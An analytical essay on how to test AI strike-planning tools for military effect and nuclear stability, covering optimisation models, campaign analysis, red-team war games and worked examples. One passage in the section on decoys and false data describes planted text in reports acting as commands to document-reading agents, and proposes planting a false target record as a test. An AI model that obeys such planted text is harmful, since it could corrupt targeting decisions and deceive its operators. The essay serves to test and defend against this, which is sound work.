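| Readiness | A daily limit on available aircraft, crews and launchers | The plan uses crews who need rest |
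| Timing | Earliest and latest times for each strike, and a required order | Aircraft arrive before anyone has cleared their route |
| Slow damage assessment | Each day's plan uses only the reports that have arrived | The plan assumes that staff know at once what they hit |
| Withheld targets | $x_{ijt} = 0$ for every site on the list | A strike hits a warning radar, or the people who could end the war |
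| Limits on civilian harm | A limit on estimated harm per strike, in total, or both | Many small harms add up |
| An opponent who adapts | Target positions and success rates that depend on earlier strikes | Later strikes achieve much less than the forecast |

The US Air Force has used mathematical programming to plan its conventional bombs and missiles since 1965. *Sortie optimization and munitions planning* (Brown, Coulter and Washburn, 1993) describes its main model, HEAVY ATTACK, which assigns weapons to aircraft and flights to targets. The model chooses the best delivery tactics for each kind of forecast weather and maximises the expected target value destroyed in a single period.

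If a tool's objective covers only one period, weapons saved for the next add nothing to its score. Suppose a planner has 30 weapons, each with a 0.8 chance of success, and 30 targets worth one point each. There is an even chance that ten targets worth five points each will appear on day five. Firing everything on the first day scores 24 on average. Holding ten weapons back scores 16 on the first day, but the later targets add an average of 20, for a total of 36. A one-day test would therefore favour the wrong plan. It would also unfairly favour a tool that ignored the reserve, so testers should compare tools only when all of them must keep the same reserve.

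Slow damage assessment increases the number of weapons a plan needs. If each weapon has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, a staff that can't see its results has to fire two at each of 100 targets, or 200 in all, to destroy 96 on average. If it can see which targets survived the first 100 shots, it needs only about 20 more. A plan that assumed immediate reports would therefore be about 80 weapons short if the reports took a week and the staff could not wait for them. Testers can measure this effect by delaying the reports they feed to the tool.

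A limit on civilian harm can apply to each strike, to the whole campaign or to both. The limit that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza applied to each Hamas operative, and such a limit does not cap the total. If planners expect an average of 0.2 civilian deaths per strike, every strike may meet a limit of one death per strike, but 500 strikes would kill about 100 civilians. A tool that proposes more targets will lead to a higher total under the same limit.

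An opponent that adapts is the hardest constraint to model. If a force fires ten weapons a day for ten days, each with a 0.8 chance of success, a model with a passive opponent predicts 80 hits. If the opponent learns to hide better after three days and the chance falls to 0.4, the expected total is 52. The modeller can write such reactions in advance, have a program search for the opponent's most damaging response, or have a human team play the opponent. Written reactions are easy to repeat, but they test the tool only against reactions the modeller thought of. A human team is more inventive but plays differently each time.

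A defender also faces campaign constraints. Norkin wrote his models to plan defence against air attack while limiting the risk of losing the assets being defended. A government could use the same kind of model to test whether its own warning sites would survive a rival's plan.

### Campaign analysis

Once the constraints are set, a tester has to work out what a plan would achieve. Scholars of military operations call this campaign analysis. In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman (2021) point out that security scholars used the method widely although nobody had formally defined or standardised it. They divide it into six steps, which a tester could apply to a planning tool.

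1. Choose the question, such as whether the tool's plans destroy more of an opponent's warning system than the staff's own plans do.
2. Develop a scenario, including how the war began and what each side wants.
3. Build a model of the fighting.
4. Assign values to its inputs, such as stocks and success rates.
5. Vary those values to see which ones change the answer.
6. Interpret and present the results.

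The scenario needs political aims as well as forces. RAND's *An Objectives-Based Approach to Military Campaign Analysis* recommends starting from objectives. A tester who skips that step will probably count destroyed targets because they are easy to count.

Tecott and Halterman recommend what they call the input distribution approach, in which the analyst gives the model a range of values for each uncertain input and reports the resulting range of outcomes. They demonstrated it by replicating and extending Wu's model of Chinese nuclear survivability and Barry Posen's 1991 analysis of NATO's prospects against the Warsaw Pact.

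In the invented case of 200 known launchers and 400 weapons, two at each launcher, suppose the analyst replaces the fixed 0.8 chance of success per weapon with equal chances that the true figure is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The average number of surviving launchers is then 18, eight or two respectively. The chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.03 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the true figure is 0.9. A leader who saw only the 4.5 per cent might conclude that a disarming strike was unlikely to work but worth considering in an emergency. The briefing should add that the strike has almost no chance of destroying every launcher unless the most optimistic assumption is correct.

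The model that scores a plan should also be separate from the tool that wrote it. Suppose a program considers 100 plans that are all worth 50 points, but its estimates are typically off by about five points in either direction. It will choose the plan it overestimates most, which will appear to be worth about 62. If it considers 10,000 such plans, the winner will appear to be worth about 69 but will still be worth 50. A faster program overestimates its chosen plan by more because it can consider more plans. Scoring that plan with a model that makes different errors removes most of this effect.

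### The same scenario with and without the tool

The most direct way to measure a tool's contribution is to give the same problem to staffs with and without it. Testers should assign people at random, give both groups the same intelligence and stocks, and have judges score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If both groups get 24 hours, the test shows whether the tool improves the plan. If each group stops when it is ready, the test also shows whether the tool saves time, but it becomes harder to tell whether a difference in quality comes from the tool or from the time spent.

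Staffs are expensive, so researchers may replace them with language models. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, had GPT-5.1 play out a war over Taiwan 100 times for each of four sets of assumptions. The possible outcomes included victory for either side, stalemate, negotiation and "catastrophic escalation". Counting catastrophic escalation improves on a test that counts only victories, because readers can see whether a force that wins more often also produces more disasters.

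The number of runs limits what such a test can detect. If 10 of 100 runs end in catastrophe, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 17 per cent. Researchers would need about 700 runs of each version to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 10 per cent from one of 15. But more runs only improve the estimate of how GPT-5.1 behaves in that scenario. They can't correct a wrong assumption about Chinese or American leaders.

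War games test a different skill. In the benchmark *WGSR-Bench* (2025), AI players did better than ordinary people but worse than professional and elite players, though newer models may have closed that gap. But a high-ranking player is good at winning under the game's rules, and in Payne's simulated crises the rules rewarded escalation.

### Worst cases and the Missile Load Planner

Sensitivity analysis asks how much the result changes when an input changes. Worst-case analysis looks for the plan that does best if the inputs turn out as badly as they plausibly could. Royset (2022), in *On Robustness in Nonconvex Optimization with Application to Defense Planning*, writes the worst-case problem in this form:

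$$\min_{x} \max_{u \in U} f(u, x)$$

Here $x$ is the plan, $u$ is the uncertain inputs, $U$ is the set of values they might take, and $f$ is the cost. For each plan, the program finds the values of $u$ that raise its cost most, then picks the plan whose worst cost is lowest. Royset calls such a plan robust. It usually costs a little more than the plan that would be best if the expected values were correct, and Royset wanted a quick way to estimate the difference.

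His most detailed example is the Missile Load Planner, a model by Brown and Kline for the US Navy. A warship carries a limited number of missiles, and planners have to load it before they know which mission it will get. The program divides a finite stock of many types of missile among a group of ships so that they can handle a range of possible missions and war plans. A plan scores higher for each mission the ships can perform, weighted by priority. It loses points for sending too few ships, carrying too few missiles, substituting a less suitable type or changing what a ship already has on board. A typical case has 6,756 variables and 3,435 constraints.

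Royset treated the number of missiles each mission requires as uncertain and let every requirement change by one missile. He then compared his quick estimate of the worst-case cost with the true value in 24 versions of the problem.

| Missile requirements | Penalty for changing a ship's load | Cost of the ordinary plan | Worst-case cost of the robust plan | Quick estimate of that cost | Error in the estimate |
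|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1,584 | 1,968 | 6,934 | 313% |
| Medium | 0 | 4,414 | 4,860 | 8,564 | 83% |
| High | 20 | 16,058 | 16,650 | 17,138 | 3% |

The errors of 3 to 313 per cent across the 24 cases are in the shortcut, not in the missile loads. The shortcut overestimated the cost of robustness every time. Protecting against the change raised the cost by 24 per cent in the first case, 4 per cent in the last, and less than 10 per cent in most. A planner who trusted the shortcut might have wrongly decided that a safer load was unaffordable.

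The shortcut always gave too low a figure in Royset's other two examples, a search for a lost aircraft and a set of army investments. Its median error over all 54 versions of the three problems was 12 per cent. It is therefore useful for deciding which plans need a closer look, but a staff should calculate the worst case in full for any important plan. The full calculation took little extra work for the Missile Load Planner, because Royset could tell in advance that the worst case was always a higher requirement.

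In the search example, one aircraft has 20 hours to search an area of 20 squares for floating debris. If its sensor covers a strip 20 miles wide, the best plan for searching up to 16 squares has a 28 per cent chance of missing the debris. If the strip might be only 10 miles wide, the best plan for that case has a 48 per cent chance of missing it. A target-finding tool that passed its test with good sensors could likewise miss more targets in a war, when the sensors may be damaged or the weather bad.

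Worst-case analysis covers only the chosen set $U$ of possibilities. If a missile count is uncertain by one, a planner can easily list them all. It is harder to cover uncertainty about whether an opponent would treat the loss of a radar as the start of a nuclear attack, because there is no agreed range to search and the answer may depend on that day's news. Testers can include this uncertainty as two or three separate scenarios. They should state which uncertainties they tested if they describe a plan as robust.

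### Decoys, false data and tired staff

The plans above depend on data that an opponent will try to corrupt. A military can test how the tool handles such deception fairly easily because it can set up its own decoys and knows which vehicles are real. The test should check whether the tool's confidence is justified. If it marks 100 vehicles as 90 per cent certain to be launchers, about 90 of them should be launchers. If only 60 are, the tool is overconfident even though most of its labels are right. This matters for stability because, in Wu's account of "first strike uncertainty", an attacker's lack of confidence deters it. A tool that gives wrongly high confidence estimates could remove that deterrent even if neither side's weapons had changed.

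Agents that read documents also need to be tested against text that an opponent has planted in a report. Such text can act as a command to the model, and Richard and colleagues note that checking the format of incoming data doesn't detect this. Testers could plant a false record that a communications bunker has become an ordinary warehouse, then see whether the site moves onto the target list and whether anybody notices.

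*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes tests of this kind for nuclear command systems. It is the proposal closest to the nuclear setting, but much less detailed than the one by Richard and colleagues. Testers would measure how often a model confidently makes things up, under a wide range of realistic conditions and with data like those it would use in service. They would look for automation bias by watching people use the system when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system with known methods and see how it and its operators responded.

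In a trial with human staff, testers could put five errors into 50 plans and count how many the staff caught. They would also have to count how many good plans the staff rejected, because officers who distrusted everything would catch all five errors but get no benefit from the tool. Running the trial with rested staff and again at the end of a long shift would show how much fatigue weakens their checking. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* describes a NATO experiment that could make such trials more realistic. In it, generative AI writes unexpected diplomatic events during a game to test how alliance members react to ambiguity.

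FAS wants the Pentagon's digital and AI office and Strategic Command to run the assessments. It would also give that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal. That would involve AI specialists in decisions about nuclear modernisation that they might otherwise hear about late. The memo gives no passing score for the assessments. It warns that using AI to track other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race, but its tests would miss that risk because they look for faults in the system, and a rival would be most alarmed by a tracker that had none.

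### Passing every test and still harming stability

Horowitz lists several ways AI could damage stability, including machine miscalculation, accidents, the bypassing of human checks and the speed of war. Accuracy tests help with miscalculation and some accidents but do little about speed, and a more accurate tool may make a war move faster.

In war games over Taiwan, described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), teams used nuclear weapons eight times. In seven cases, a China team used them first because it was facing conventional defeat and gambled on reversing it. In the eighth, an American team used them first because it mistakenly believed it was losing. The fighting tended to start well for China and then turn against it, with heavy losses to its amphibious fleet between the third and fifth weeks.

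A planning tool that found a faster way to sink that fleet would score highly in any ordinary test, because its targets would be real, its damage estimates would be correct, and it would break no rule about nuclear sites. But it would bring forward the situation in which most of the China teams' nuclear use happened. A test should therefore report how close each plan brings the opponent to a defeat it might not accept, so that commanders can decide whether to slow down, leave a way out or prepare a message. This doesn't mean that the United States should avoid winning, since losing has its own costs and eight cases in a game are little evidence.

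A RAND study of American long-range strikes in a war over Taiwan weighs military effectiveness, the survival of the striking force and the management of escalation together, because China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The *Guide to Analytic Techniques* (2021), which the Pentagon research programme SMA prepared for Strategic Command, describes ways to assess a competitor's interests and intentions as a whole. Both could supply the questions for a software test, though neither is one itself.

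If testers add the escalation result to a total score, a tool that alarms the opponent can make up for it by destroying more targets, and the relative weight of the two is a guess. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) instead proposes five criteria for AI-enabled combat systems, and a system must meet a minimum on each before full deployment. Testers could add the opponent's reaction as a further criterion with its own minimum. That minimum would still be a judgement, but it would be visible, and political leaders could set it.

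### An illustration of a two-sided test

The following illustrative test uses invented forces and results. Blue and Red are fighting a conventional war, and both have nuclear weapons. Red has 50 nuclear missiles, supported by a total of ten radars, command posts and communications sites. Blue's planners know about six of the ten. Blue has 1,000 conventional weapons and must have at least 200 left after 30 days.

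Blue staffs write three plans: one without the tool, one with it, and one with the tool and a rule that protects the six known sites. Independent modellers then work out what each plan would do. Ten Red teams play against each plan without seeing it. They receive only what Red's surviving sensors and radios would report, in the order and with the delays a real headquarters would experience. Each team estimates how many of its nuclear missiles could still fire and then chooses what to do.

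| Result | Staff alone | Staff with the tool | Tool and protected sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue targets destroyed in 30 days | 300 | 450 | 430 |
| Blue weapons left | 250 | 200 | 210 |
| Nuclear-related sites hit | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Red missiles that could really still fire | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Red teams' average estimate of that number | 45 | 25 | 42 |
| Red teams that prepared to use nuclear weapons | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

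The tool does very well by Blue's own measures. It destroys 50 percent more targets, keeps the required reserve and damages no nuclear missiles. But the Red teams have lost radars and radio links, and they think half their missiles are gone. A stability index based on the true figure would show no change, whereas one based on Red's belief would show a much stronger reason to fire early. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, require that neither side have a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. The plan in the middle column fails that standard, and the ordinary tests would not have revealed it.

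Blue gives up 20 targets, or about 4 per cent, under the protective rule, which removes most of the alarm. The remaining hit is on one of the four sites that Blue didn't know about. In real results, protecting the sites might mean giving up far more targets, or Red might panic anyway.

Ten teams per plan would also be too few. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as one team against five, in either direction, about one time in seven. With 20 teams per plan and the same proportions, it would do so about one time in 70. Finding 60 Red teams of experienced people would be difficult, so researchers might use language models for a first round and people for the plans that look dangerous. Payne thinks simulated crises could help to probe deterrence arrangements and test ways of communicating, but only once researchers know where the models' reasoning differs from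 human reasoning.

A small change to the test would measure Red's fear of the software itself. Testers could tell half the Red teams that Blue has a powerful planning tool, whether or not Blue used one. If those teams prepared to fire more often than the others after identical strikes, their belief about the tool would be causing harm that no improvement in the tool could fix. Testers should then repeat the test with the roles reversed, since Blue's leaders will eventually have to react to a rival with similar software.

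### Secrecy, missing answers and alarming results

Outside researchers can't run this test on a real tool with real target lists. FAS notes that realistic tests could involve highly sensitive military information. Invented data are safer to share, but a tool may behave differently with the actual databases. Officers with access to the data could run the test, but they may work for the commander who wants the tool. A cleared team from outside that command would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the government published the method and let outsiders criticise it.

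Testers can check some parts of a plan. They can time flights, count the decoys that fooled the software, and compare damage forecasts with the results of conventional strikes. Nobody can check a forecast of how a nuclear war would end, and an opponent's thresholds are almost as hard to establish. American officers playing Red bring American ideas of what Red fears. Retired Chinese or Russian officers would probably play Red better, and using fictional forces would let them join an unofficial game without revealing secrets. Testers would have to consider that these officers might shade their answers to make Blue more cautious.

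Test results could themselves weaken strategic stability. If a test found that an attack would leave a rival with three warheads instead of 12, the government would learn that a first strike was more attractive than it had thought, and if the finding leaked, the rival would learn it too. Announcing the opposite result would do little to reassure anyone, because a government would say that its tool posed no threat whether or not that was true.

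A government could reduce this risk by deciding before the test who will see the results and what it will do if the tool fails. It could also test separately how well the tool avoids warning radars and how well it finds launchers. Sharing the radar results with a rival would reveal little about how to defeat the tool, though the list of radars would have to stay secret. The launcher results would be dangerous to publish and tempting to act on. A government might prefer to skip the launcher test, but then it would not know how worried its rival should be.
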